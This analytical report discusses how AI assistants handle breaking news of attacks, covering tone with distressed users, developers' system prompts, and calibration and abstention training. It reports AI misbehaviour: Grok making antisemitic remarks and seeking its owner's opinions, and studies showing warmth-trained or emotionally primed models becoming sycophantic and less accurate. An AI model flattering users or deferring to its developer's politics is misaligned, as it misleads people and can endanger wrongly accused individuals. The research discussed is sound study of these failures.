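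An assistant would make the same mistake if it answered a question about the Ostrand anarchists with "some blame anarchists, while others disagree." That answer suggests that there are two sides to the accusation, even though no evidence supports it.

On the other hand, whoever corrects a premise has to decide what is true, and may choose sources that share their politics. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* offers some support for this concern. When chatbots with search checked political claims, they cited the fact-checking site PolitiFact most often, followed by outlets such as the Associated Press and CNN. NewsGuard gave nearly 99% of the sources a good credibility rating, but taken together they leaned left.

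A correction can be true even if its sources lean politically, but that lean can affect which claims people check, and a conservative user may reject a correct answer because of the outlet it cites. Citing the police statement, the charges or the full video partly solves this, because the user can examine the evidence without trusting a newsroom. But official statements can also be wrong. After the Minneapolis shooting on January 14, an assistant might have used the government's statement to correct a user who rightly doubted that the wounded man had attacked anyone.

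The case against false balance is strongest on checkable facts, such as who has been charged, when a message appeared, what a video shows or whether a magazine published a story. If the user gets one of these wrong, the assistant should say so plainly, whichever party the correction helps. The worry about partisan correction applies more to labels, causes and remedies. If a user calls a killing murder or terrorism before any court has ruled, the assistant can use a neutral word and explain what the authorities have decided so far, and need not argue about the user's word.

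Corrections should also be short. After the assistant tells the resident of Ostrand that it found nothing linking anarchists to the attack, adding a paragraph in defence of anarchism would be taking sides. If the resident replies that the police are protecting the anarchists, the assistant can say what evidence would change its answer, such as a charge against a member of the group or a message that police had confirmed as genuine.

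## What tone suits people who are grieving, frightened or angry?

An assistant should usually give people who are grieving, frightened or angry a short, plain answer that starts with the help they need most. If someone has died, it can acknowledge the death in a sentence. The CDC's principles for crisis communication include expressing empathy. But an assistant trained to sound caring may become less accurate, and many people value sympathy less when they know a machine wrote it.

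People write to an assistant about the same attack for very different reasons.

| Who is writing | What they might write | What to give first |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody in danger | "I can hear shots, I'm under the ticket desk" | The emergency number and the latest police instructions, in very few words |
| Somebody looking for a relative | "My brother isn't answering his phone" | The police phone line for relatives |
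| A bereaved person | "They told us this morning that she died" | One sentence about the death, then help with whatever they asked |
| A distressed onlooker | "I can't stop reading about this" | What police have confirmed and when they will speak next |
| An angry partisan | "When will somebody deal with these animals?" | What police have said about the attacker, without a lecture on manners |
| Somebody who wants a joke about the dead | "Give me your best Ostrand joke" | A one-line refusal |

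The assistant often can't tell whether the person asking is grieving, frightened or angry. "How many dead at Ostrand?" could come from a student or from a woman whose husband works at the station. A plain answer suits both, because it isn't cheerful and doesn't assume the person is grieving.

### Helping without making people talk

Psychological first aid is help for people in the first hours and days after a disaster, and volunteers can learn it without becoming therapists. The World Health Organization's 2011 guide sums it up as "look, listen and link". Helpers check that people are safe, ask what they need, and connect them with family, information and services. Helpers stay calm and don't press anyone to describe what happened.

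An older method, debriefing, did the opposite by having counsellors take survivors through the event in detail soon afterwards. Suzanna Rose and colleagues reviewed the trials in 2002 and found that a single session did not prevent post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). In one trial, people who had a session were more likely to have PTSD a year later.

The evidence for psychological first aid is modest. *A Systematic Literature Search on Psychological First Aid* (Dieltjens, Moonens and colleagues, 2014) found too little evidence to develop guidelines for the Belgian Red Cross. *The Effectiveness and Implementation of Psychological First Aid as a Therapeutic Intervention* (Wang, Norman and colleagues, 2024) found 20 studies, which suggested that it reduces anxiety and helps people function. The results for PTSD and depression were less convincing. According to *Leveraging the Single-Session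 Intervention approach to address psychological distress*, the help in those studies ranged from one session to two years of treatment, so the average result is a poor guide to any one version.

*Effectiveness of psychological first aid in infectious disease pandemics* reports that helpers can give psychological first aid by phone or video. A text-based assistant can't see that someone is shaking or walk them somewhere quiet, but it can put safety first, give practical help and let the user decide whether to talk. It shouldn't ask a survivor to describe what they saw, even to show interest.

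*Tragedies & Journalists* (2003), a guide from the Dart Center, which trains journalists to report on trauma, tells reporters that they can say they are sorry for a person's loss but should never say "I understand" or "I know how you feel". An assistant has even less basis for saying either. The guide also rules out stock phrases such as "closure" and "a shocked community mourns the death". News stories are full of these phrases, so a model trained on such stories probably needs to be told to avoid the phrases.

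Gavin Rees, a Dart Center adviser, writes in *Navigating Trauma in Journalism* that people typically experience trauma as a loss of control. An assistant can return a little control by offering a choice, such as between looking up the hospital's number and going through what police have said.

Relatives of missing people need particular care. The Dart Center advises reporters to make clear to relatives that the story is not an obituary. An assistant can do something similar by using the present tense, such as asking what a missing brother "is wearing" rather than what he "was wearing".

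The Dart Center's *Working With Victims and Survivors* (2020) also advises journalists not to be the ones who break the news of a death. An assistant can't always avoid this. If police have published the names of the dead and a user asks whether her brother is among them, a vague answer would be cruel and dishonest. The assistant can tell her that the list includes a man with her brother's name and age, that it can't confirm he is her brother, and that the police can do so through their line for relatives.

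### Graphic detail and endless updates

In *It matters what you see*, Holman, Garfin and Silver (2024) review research on how news coverage of violence affects people, including a survey they published in 2014. Two to four weeks after the Boston Marathon bombing, they questioned 4,675 people in representative samples from Boston, New York and the rest of the United States. They asked how many hours a day people had spent on coverage of the bombing in the week after the attack, counting television, radio, print, news sites and social media. They also measured acute stress, whose symptoms include nightmares and unwanted memories.

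Following six or more hours of coverage a day predicted acute stress more strongly than being at the bombing did. People who followed that much coverage were nine times as likely to report high acute stress as people who followed very little. About 5% of respondents reported symptoms that severe, according to The Conversation, so most heavy viewers did not have them.

The survey can't show that the coverage caused the stress. The researchers adjusted for participants' mental health before the bombing, which makes it less likely that the link arose only because anxious people watch more news. But the bombing itself may have frightened some people more than others, and the most frightened may then have watched the most. Silver told The Conversation that the conclusions were not causal. In later work, the team found that more coverage predicted more distress, which predicted more viewing after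 the next tragedy, so the influence seems to run both ways.

Other researchers have found the same link elsewhere. *Media exposure predicts acute stress and probable acute stress disorder* connected acute stress in China early in the COVID-19 outbreak with the amount, form and content of the coverage people saw. Holman and her colleagues also found that the more often Americans had seen bloody images of the Boston bombing, the more symptoms they had six months later, even after adjusting for total hours of coverage. Experiments could show whether coverage causes the symptoms, but most have used fictional violence. The few that used real images mainly asked small groups of students how unpleasant the pictures were or what they felt.

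News coverage can also help people. In 1998, a car bomb killed 29 people in Omagh, Northern Ireland. In *A Community Study of the Psychological Effects of the Omagh Car Bomb*, 90% of residents surveyed said the media had helped by telling them where to get support. Two-thirds said the media had helped them come to terms with the bombing, though people directly exposed to it were less positive.

An assistant should therefore leave out graphic detail unless the user asks for it or needs it. "Five people died of gunshot wounds" is complete without a description of the wounds. Most of this research concerns pictures and hours of coverage, so applying it to a sentence of text is a guess, but the reader loses almost nothing when the gore is left out. The assistant should also ask before displaying a disturbing photo or video, since someone checking whether a clip is real may only need to know what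 it shows.

If someone has asked for the latest news eight times since midnight, the assistant can say that nothing has changed since the 11:30 statement and that police will speak again at nine. That gives the person a reason to put the phone down, without telling them how much news they should read.

### Does a warmer tone make answers worse?

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's answers from 1,617 conversations with people in a warmer style while keeping the facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten answers: two sizes of Llama, Mistral Small, Qwen and GPT-4o. The original and warm versions of each model answered the same questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

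The warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average, with increases ranging from 4.9 points for general knowledge to 8.6 for medicine. The paper's abstract gives 10 to 30 points, more than any of these averages, presumably because it describes particular models in harder conditions. When the user's message expressed sadness, the average gap grew to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness did not change the gap significantly.

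The warm models were also more likely to accept a user's mistake. When a message contained both a wrong belief and an emotion, their error rate was 12.1 percentage points higher than that of the original models. A resident of Ostrand who writes "I can't stop crying, it was the anarchists, wasn't it?" combines the two.

Any kind of training can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, blunt style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, also tended to increase errors, but the increase was smaller and inconsistent.

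Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute the conclusion that warmth makes models less accurate. They trained three small models on 15,870 conversations of the same kind, some in their original wording and some rewritten to be warm. Training on the original wording lowered scores about as much as training on the warm version, or more. One model's score on maths problems fell by 27 points with the original wording and by 23 with the warm version. Shi and colleagues attribute the losses to the mismatch between casual conversations and factual tests. When they used training examples closer to the test questions, most of the losses shrank, even with warm answers.

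Shi and colleagues make a good case that some of the damage comes from the training material, but their own results suggest that warmth may also be partly to blame. One of their tests measures whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says without pressure. Even with the closer examples, warm training lowered all three models' scores on this test by 9 to 23 points. Training that matched the tone to the task did better every time. It seems safer to use warmth where a person needs it than to add it to every answer. Both teams used older or small models and neither asked about breaking news, so the size of the effect in today's assistants is unknown.

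An emotional message can also distract a model from the question. In Shi and colleagues' tests, one untrained model's accuracy on medical problems fell from 43% to 29% when the questions included emotional remarks. The model sometimes referred people to crisis support instead of answering. Someone who asks in a panic which hospital is treating the injured needs the hospital's name first, and the assistant can add a support line after it.

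Distress can make a model hold back criticism too. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, gave seven models Reddit posts in which people described their own behaviour. Each model first judged the writer as someone other than the user, then replied to the same post as if the user had written it. In these replies, the models withheld between 28% and 46% of the critical judgements they had made earlier. Most withheld more after learning about the user's emotional state, and loneliness and distress had the largest effects.

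After an attack, a frightened user may want help posting a stranger's photo and calling him the suspect. The assistant can be kind about it, but it has to say that the man may be innocent and that the post could put him in danger.

The assistant shouldn't tell an angry user to calm down. It can agree that the killings are appalling and still correct a false accusation, since the user has reason to be angry about a murder even if they're wrong about who did it.

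### Should an assistant say that it is sad?

People tend to rate AI-written sympathy highly, but less so when they know an AI wrote it. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Perry and colleagues, 2025), more than 6,000 participants across nine studies rated the same AI-written messages as more empathic, supportive and authentic when led to believe a human had written them, according to Hebrew University. Most of the difference came from messages that emphasised shared feeling and care.

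*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports four studies with 691 participants in total. Participants chose a human's response over an AI's 57% to 62% of the time, yet they rated the AI responses as more empathetic and said those responses made them feel more heard. In one study, the AI responses scored 0.8 points higher for empathy on a seven-point scale. The gap shrank to 0.2 when the human responses came from trained crisis responders and other people picked for their skill.

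The humans in these studies were strangers, and most participants were imagining a misfortune. A clumsy message from a friend may comfort a bereaved person more than a polished one from an assistant. So an assistant can reasonably ask whether someone is with the user, though it shouldn't use the question to avoid helping.

An assistant that writes "I am heartbroken" claims to feel grief, which nobody has shown assistants can do, so its developer can't vouch for the claim. TheSentence also draws attention away from the person who died, and it is the kind of sympathy that people discounted most in Rubin and colleagues' studies. Some people would still want an assistant to write it, because people say such things by convention and an answer without them can sound indifferent.

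An assistant can tell someone whose sister has died, "I'm sorry about your sister." Most readers will take this as a condolence, not a report of the assistant's feelings. A developer that wants to avoid any doubt could use "Losing your sister like this is terrible", which makes no claim about the assistant. The assistant shouldn't volunteer that it has no feelings, but if the person asks, it should answer honestly and briefly.

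### Three replies to one message

At 7:30 on the evening of the Ostrand shooting, a woman writes that her brother catches the 6:15 train at Ostrand every day and isn't answering his phone. She has heard that two people died, and asks whether he is dead. Police have just opened a phone line for relatives.

A cold reply might read:

> The central hospital has reported two deaths. Police have not released the victims' names. I cannot determine your brother's condition. Official sources may have more information.

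An effusive one might read:

> I'm so, so sorry. My heart is breaking for you, and I can only imagine how terrified you must be. Your love for your brother really shines through. Try to stay hopeful. I'm sure he's safe and will call any minute! I'm here for as long as you want to talk.

A plain reply might read:

> I don't know whether your brother has been hurt. Police haven't named the two people who died. You can ring their line for relatives on 555-0142, and it will help to have his full name, age and description ready. Phone networks often jam after an attack, so his not answering doesn't tell you much yet. A text may get through when a call doesn't. This is a frightening wait. If somebody can sit with you while you ring, it may help to ask them now.

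The cold reply is accurate, but it refers her to "official sources" without giving her the phone number. The word "status" also makes her brother sound like an object being tracked.

The effusive reply is worse. She has just asked whether her brother is dead, so she may take "I'm so, so sorry" as a yes. The assistant then promises that he is safe, though nobody knows whether he is, and invites her to keep chatting when she ought to be ringing the police.

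The plain reply answers her question first, so she doesn't have to search for the answer, and then gives her something to do. It mentions her fear once, after the practical help, without suggesting that the assistant shares it. No experiment has compared these three replies, so preferring the plain one is a judgement based on the research above and the practice of people who work with survivors.

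If she writes the next day that her brother has died, the order should change. The assistant can begin by saying it is sorry, then help with what she asks, whether that is writing to his employer or understanding what happens at an inquest. It shouldn't tell her how grief usually unfolds unless she wants to know.

### Jokes about the dead

People start making jokes about disasters almost at once, and their sense of what is "too soon" changes with time. Peter McGraw and colleagues reported in 2014 that people found jokes about Hurricane Sandy least funny about two weeks after it struck and funniest about three weeks after that. Because the study was about a hurricane, we can't use it to determine when jokes about the Ostrand massacre become acceptable.

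In the first days after a tragedy, an assistant should decline to make fun of the people who were killed. A one-sentence refusal is enough, such as "I won't write jokes about the people who died at Ostrand". A lecture on compassion might provoke the user into trying again. The risk of hurting someone is greatest with a reply bot, because a victim's family could see the joke under a news post within minutes.

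The argument against refusing is that dark humour helps some people cope and that a joke in a private chat hurts nobody, which is a good reason not to refuse every joke that mentions a tragedy. A survivor may want to laugh about the awful hospital food, a satirist may want to mock a minister who announced the wrong death toll, and a son writing a eulogy may want a funny story about his father's driving. An assistant can help with all of these, because none mocks the dead the way a joke about how they were shot would.

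When the victim is a politician, the assistant should apply the same rule whichever party they belonged to.

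## What do AI developers tell their assistants to do?

AI developers tell their assistants to admit when their information may be out of date and to treat political opponents alike. Their published rules hardly mention attacks or disasters, so an assistant asked about Ostrand station has to rely on general rules about uncertainty, sources and distress. Some of these rules suit the first hours of an attack, but others could make the answer worse.

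### Trained rules and system prompts

A developer can train a rule into a model or write it into the system prompt. To train a rule, the developer typically has the model produce many answers and rewards those that follow the rule, which gradually changes the numbers inside the model. This can take weeks, and the developer has to check that nothing else got worse. Every product that uses the trained model then gets the rule.

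A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the company places before the user's first message. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, explains that editing it doesn't require a full model update. A company can therefore edit it within hours of an event, and new chats start with the new text. But a model may follow an instruction loosely, and the edit affects only the products that use that prompt.

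OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents that guide training. OpenAI has the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls its formal framework for model behaviour. Models should obey the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, in a set order of authority. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) announced a major revision on February 12, 2025, and OpenAI has updated the Spec since. Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026 and gives it final authority over how Claude is trained.

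Neither document shows how an assistant actually behaves. Anthropic admits in *Claude's constitution* that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe OpenAI's tests of how well its models follow the Spec, and call the Spec a "north star" that the company is still working towards.

Most companies keep their system prompts private. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that Anthropic and xAI published prompts for their leading systems, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not. Anthropic's *System prompts* says the company posts one version, used in some chats with web search off, but not the versions used with search on. The published prompt therefore omits the instructions most relevant to a new attack.

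xAI's published prompts may be out of date. In September 2026, SpaceXAI's page on the code-sharing site GitHub showed that the company had last updated its collection of Grok prompts on November 18, 2025. What it tells newer versions of Grok is therefore unclear.

Google, Meta and Microsoft have said less. Google's public guidelines for the Gemini app list false disaster alerts and fake news about ongoing violence among the things Gemini should not produce. This is closer to a rule on unfolding tragedies than anything in the other companies' main documents, but it is only an aim, and the guidelines include no instructions for meeting it. Meta's suggested prompt for developers who use its Llama 4 model includes an instruction not to refuse political questions, but Meta has not published the prompt for its own assistant. Its clearest statement on breaking news is still Kaplan's explanation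 of why the company blocked questions about the Trump shooting. Microsoft's public notes on Copilot describe how it bases answers on search results and links to them, but not what it should do when early reports conflict.

### When a user reports an event the model doesn't know about

Anthropic has the clearest published rule. Its *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), last updated November 9, gives the end of May 2026 as the model's knowledge cutoff. If a user mentions a later event and Claude can't search, it "neither confirms nor denies" the claim. It should say that its information may be outdated and direct the user to web search. An assistant following this rule would not have told *Wired* that Maduro's capture never happened.

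Anthropic reached this wording in stages. PromptLayer's *What we can learn from Anthropic's system prompt updates* compares older prompts and finds that in late 2024 the company told Claude never to call such events "unverified, rumors, alleged, or inaccurate". That would prevent false denials, but it would also stop Claude from warning users about claims that really were unverified. Declining to confirm or deny is better because it leaves both possibilities open. PromptLayer also found that Anthropic later told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search automatically when asked about current news.

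Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (September 1, 2026) tells Claude to say so when it gives a name, figure or fact it can't verify, and to say it doesn't know when it has no real basis for one. A warning is enough for a death toll but not for naming a suspect, because a reader may believe the accusation anyway.

In the February 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to express uncertainty, including about recent developments. The Spec ranks possible answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking correctly puts naming an innocent man with a caveat below naming nobody. But a model can't work out from the ranking how sure to be before it answers, because the ranking doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Kalai and colleagues proposed a scoring rule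 that specifies this.

xAI takes a different approach. Suzgun and colleagues quote a Grok prompt from November 2025 that reads "Your knowledge is continuously updated - no strict knowledge cutoff". They also list November 2024 as Grok 4's knowledge cutoff, so the statement is true of the product only when a search runs. If no search runs, a model that believes it is up to date may treat its ignorance of an attack as a sign that the attack didn't happen. Nobody has tested whether this sentence has that effect.

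The same prompt encourages Grok to search X widely, including for "real time fast moving events". These searches can find true early reports as well as rumours, but the quoted instructions don't tell Grok to give a police statement more weight than a popular post.

### Whether to trust the news media

xAI tells Grok to be wary of the news media. In May 2025, somebody made what xAI called an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. xAI then published its prompts. According to *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*, an article from The Verge, they told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". In July, xAI added an instruction to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased".

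Read literally, the July instruction covers opinions, not factual reports, but a model may not distinguish between them. A columnist's theory about why somebody attacked a station deserves some suspicion. But a report that the central hospital has counted two deaths is a factual report, and in the first hours a newsroom may be the only source that has phoned the hospital.

xAI also tells Grok to look for sources that represent "all parties/stakeholders". That makes sense for an argument about gun laws, but it is a poor way to find out who fired a gun. In the case of Michael Mallinson, a balanced selection of posts would have included plenty from people who said he did it.

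The Model Spec asks OpenAI's models to describe the significant views on a disputed subject, particularly those that reliable sources support, and to give more attention to views with better evidence. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to be sceptical of low-quality websites and, when helping a journalist, to source and check facts as an exemplary journalist would. The same care with facts would be just as useful when the user is a worried resident. Neither document tells a model to ask whether a person quoted was in a position to know what they claimed.

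| Developer | Document | Event the model doesn't know about | News media as sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Model Spec, February 2025 | Express uncertainty about recent developments | Favour views that reliable sources support |
| Anthropic | Constitution, January 2026; prompts, September and November 2026 | Without search, neither confirm nor deny; point to web search | No rule for news media as a group; be sceptical of low-quality websites |
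| xAI | Grok prompts, July and November 2025 | Assume there is no strict cutoff; search X widely | Assume that media viewpoints are biased; look for sources on all sides |

The evidence doesn't support blaming these instructions for Grok's mistakes. Suzgun and colleagues point out that Grok and Claude also differ in their training data, search indexes and ways of ranking sources, any of which could explain a difference in their answers. Google and OpenAI publish no prompts, so they may have similar rules. Grok also sometimes did the opposite of what its prompt would suggest. It often cited the BBC in the February test, and it used the names of mainstream outlets to back the accusation against Mallinson.

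### Political blame and distressed users

By October 30, 2026, four days before the US midterm elections, Anthropic had added a long paragraph on politicians and parties to the Opus 5 prompt, which the September prompt for Fable 5.1 didn't have. In it, Anthropic tells Claude to show every side "the same willingness to answer, the same effort, and the same tone", and to let its answers differ only where the facts do. That condition matters after an attack, when the evidence may point to one side. The paragraph is about politicians, candidates and parties, so it doesn't quite cover a question about why anarchists are violent. In the constitution, which is broader, Anthropic asks Claude to prefer neutral words to loaded ones and to avoid false balance.

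OpenAI's February 2025 Spec also requires an objective point of view and forbids sycophancy. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz treats such rules as performance specifications, separate from safety rules. After an attack, performance and safety overlap, because an assistant that agrees with a user who names the wrong suspect can endanger that person.

xAI tells Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they are "well substantiated". Strictly applied, the condition would be enough to prevent early guesses, because an hour after a shooting nobody has good evidence of a motive.

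Anthropic's September prompt for Fable 5.1 tells Claude to avoid speculating about other people's motivations "unless specifically asked". The company put this among its rules on wellbeing, probably with a user's friends and relatives in mind, but it would also discourage Claude from volunteering a motive for an attack. The exception removes most of that protection, because users who bring up an attack often ask why somebody did it. The published Opus 5 prompts don't include the instruction, so two Claude models available at the same time had different written rules on speculating about motives.

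Both Anthropic prompts tell Claude to use a warm tone and not to dwell on painful feelings in a way that makes them stronger. The Fable 5.1 prompt also tells it to avoid bullet points and other formatting in emotional chats. Most of the wellbeing rules concern suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and losing touch with reality. None specifically covers bereavement or searching for a missing relative.

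The Opus 5 prompt also tells Claude to put the wellbeing of a person in distress ahead of "completing the task as asked". This may save a suicidal user's life. But a model that applied the rule clumsily might comfort the woman whose brother isn't answering his phone before giving her the police line. The constitution has a better rule for emergencies. It tells Claude to always give emergency contacts or basic safety information when somebody's life is at risk.

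A system prompt can also compensate for a weakness that remains after training. In its report on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic disclosed that the models had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that updates to the prompt on its own website largely fixed the problem. Those updates don't apply when other companies use Claude through its developer interface, so a company that builds a chatbot for a newspaper or a city government has to write its own instructions for how the chatbot should respond to people in distress.

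### How quickly a company can change the rules

xAI added the instruction about media bias to Grok's prompt at 7:01 p.m. Eastern time on Sunday, July 6, 2025, according to The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*. Floods had struck central Texas two days earlier, killing more than 130 people, including 27 campers and counsellors at a girls' camp. On July 8, while crews were still searching for the missing, an account on X appeared to celebrate the children's deaths. When users asked Grok about it, Grok made antisemitic remarks about the account's surname and praised Hitler. xAI deleted posts and for a time stopped Grok from replying in text.

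xAI later blamed other instructions, which it said had been active for about 16 hours. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The programmer Simon Willison searched the history of xAI's published prompts for that sentence and did not find it, so anyone relying on the published prompts would have missed an instruction that xAI blamed.

xAI's published edits coincided with changes in Grok's political answers too. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes tests in which the newspaper put the same questions to different versions of Grok. After the July 6 edit, Grok answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents since 2016. By July 11 its answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, though it still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. A user who asked which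 side was to blame for an attack could have got a different answer within a week, without any new evidence about the attack.

Grok also behaved in ways its written instructions didn't call for. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports that the model looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion, although its official prompt didn't tell it to. In a statement Willison quotes, xAI explained that Grok could identify xAI as its developer and tried to match the company's views. xAI added a line to the prompt requiring independent analysis. If Grok had also looked up Musk's opinions when asked about killings, it might have repeated Musk's theory of the motive.

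Anthropic has used prompts to tell Claude about specific events, such as who won the 2024 US presidential election. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic suspended access to two models because of US export controls, and it restored access on July 1. Claude Opus 5's training data ends before these events, so Anthropic has described them in its prompt since the version dated July 24. Under these instructions, Claude should confirm the suspension if asked, not deny that it happened, and check for newer information when it can search.

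A company could do the same within an hour of a major attack. For Ostrand, the notice might read:

> A shooting took place at Ostrand's main railway station this evening. Police confirmed it at 6:40 p.m. and closed the station. Do not deny that it happened. Search before answering questions about it. Do not name a suspect unless police or prosecutors have done so. This notice expires in 24 hours.

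The notice gives only facts that are unlikely to change, and leaves the death toll to search. It would help most when search routing fails and no search runs, because the model would still know about the shooting. Somebody at the company would have to check the police statement first, since a mistake in the notice would reach every user at once. The company would also have to decide which attacks qualify, and would probably notice one in Paris sooner than one in a small Nigerian town. Anthropic's prompts for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 contain no notice about an attack or disaster.

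### Measures outside the model

Companies can also change the product around the model. These measures don't depend on the model following instructions, but they tend to be blunt. Google turns off its AI summaries for some news searches, Perplexity withdrew its bot from X after the errors about Charlie Kirk, and Meta replaced answers about the Trump shooting with a fixed reply. Removing a bot also removes its accurate answers, but that matters little on a network where people can read the news for themselves.

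Linking to an official source is less drastic. In August 2024, after five US state election officials complained that Grok had given wrong ballot deadlines, X began directing users who asked Grok about elections to the government site vote.gov. After an attack, a company could show a link to the police page above every answer about it, with a warning that the facts are still changing. The link would be useful even if the answer below it was wrong. But people would soon scroll past a warning that appeared on every news answer, so a company would have to reserve it for events that are still unfolding and remove it afterwards.

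A product can also force a search when a question mentions a shooting or an explosion, instead of leaving the decision to the usual router. That rule would apply to "Who shot those people at Ostrand?" but perhaps not to "Is the 6:15 from Ostrand running?" It would also have missed the name search that produced Google's false summary after the Kirk shooting. A sudden rise in searches for a place or a person, which search companies can already detect, might be a better trigger.

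## Which of these norms can be trained?

Developers can probably train a model to hold back when its sources don't support an answer, to search when a question concerns the news, and to cite its sources. The evidence is strongest for holding back, but most of the experiments from 2025 and 2026 used small models and questions with settled answers. Training also can't supply information that police haven't released yet.

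### How a model acquires a habit

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, and many of the texts about shootings in its training data name a gunman. Developers then shape the model's behaviour in four main ways, which they usually combine.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, such as one that gives the Ostrand death toll with its source and says that police have not named anyone. In preference training, people or another AI model compare pairs of answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model typically writes a group of answers to one question, a program or grading model scores each, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Training on written principles replaces many separate judgements with a document. In Anthropic's 2022 version, a model criticised and rewrote its own answers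 using a list of principles, then used principles to choose between pairs of answers.

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does sometimes. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained tiny language models on puzzle games in which a key usually opens a chest, but the player should try a hammer after two failures. When the example games showed that switch in 1 of 23 decisions that followed two failures, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned it. When they showed it in 1 of 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it, and the models became even less likely to switch. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs at the 1-in-232 level learned it.

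These were toy models, but the same may apply to restraint. If a model hardly ever writes "police have not said who fired", its developer should probably start with example answers and add rewards later.

### Rewards for honest confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning often gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a model loses no points by guessing wildly. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) had the model also state its confidence, q, between 0 and 1, and subtracted the square of the difference between q and the answer's score. A right answer then earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q².

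Suppose a model answers that only one gunman attacked Ostrand station, and claims like this turn out right 60% of the time. If it states 90% confidence, its reward is 0.99 when right and −0.81 when wrong, for an average of 0.27. If it states 60%, its reward is 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, for an average of 0.36. In general, if an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². The model gets the highest average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that probability as its confidence.

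The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that came with short texts. They removed some or all of the relevant text for two-thirds of the questions, which makes the task a little like answering from early news reports. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 0.37 under ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.03 with the new reward. Accuracy was almost the same, at 63.0% under ordinary training and 62.1% with the new reward. On six other sets of questions, the new reward helped less, with a gap of 0.21 compared with 0.46 under ordinary training.

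The improvement may not carry over to new subjects at all. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026), training on the squared error alone cut the gap on trivia questions from 42 points to 16 but left it at about 33 on school maths problems. A developer who wants a model to state its confidence honestly when discussing shootings should therefore include news events in the training. *RL-ARC* (2026) describes a newer variant in which the model also states its confidence in its reasoning.

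This reward also doesn't discourage a model from guessing. If the model accurately reports its confidence p, its average reward is p², which is never negative, so even a 10% guess at the gunman's name scores slightly higher than silence. The model would learn to add "I'm only 10% sure", but naming the man could still harm him.

### Rewards for declining

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. If every answer in a group is either wrong or a refusal, a right-or-wrong reward scores them all the same and the model learns nothing from them. With three scores, refusals score higher than wrong answers, and any right answers score higher than refusals.

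The test used CRAG, a set of factual questions, which the small Llama 3.1 8B model answered from retrieved pages. After training, wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and right ones rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. The same training with a right-or-wrong reward produced more right answers, 60.3%, but also 39.5% wrong ones. Losing about four right answers per hundred to avoid 20 wrong ones is worthwhile when a wrong answer may include a false accusation of murder.

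Training can also make a model too cautious. For comparison with the three-score reward, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to say "I don't know" to questions it had got wrong in all 256 attempts. Without retrieval, its wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 11.3% on average across four tests, but its right answers also fell, from 22.7% to 9.8%, because it declined almost four questions in five. The three-score reward gave a similar share of wrong answers, 12.9%, but more right answers, 18.6%.

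Even a reward for declining to answer can make a model decline too often. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention collapse", in which a model declines so consistently that the answers in a group no longer differ and learning stops. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward for declining shifts the balance between accuracy and false answers. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusted that reward during training and preserved accuracy, but beat the fixed reward on only 17 of 31 datasets.

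In the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues, a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer corresponds to a 50% confidence threshold. The 99% threshold suggested earlier for naming suspects needs a penalty of 99 points, and applying that to whole answers would probably make a model refuse to discuss attacks. It would be safer to score each claim separately and reserve the heavy penalty for accusations.

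### How reasoning training can weaken restraint

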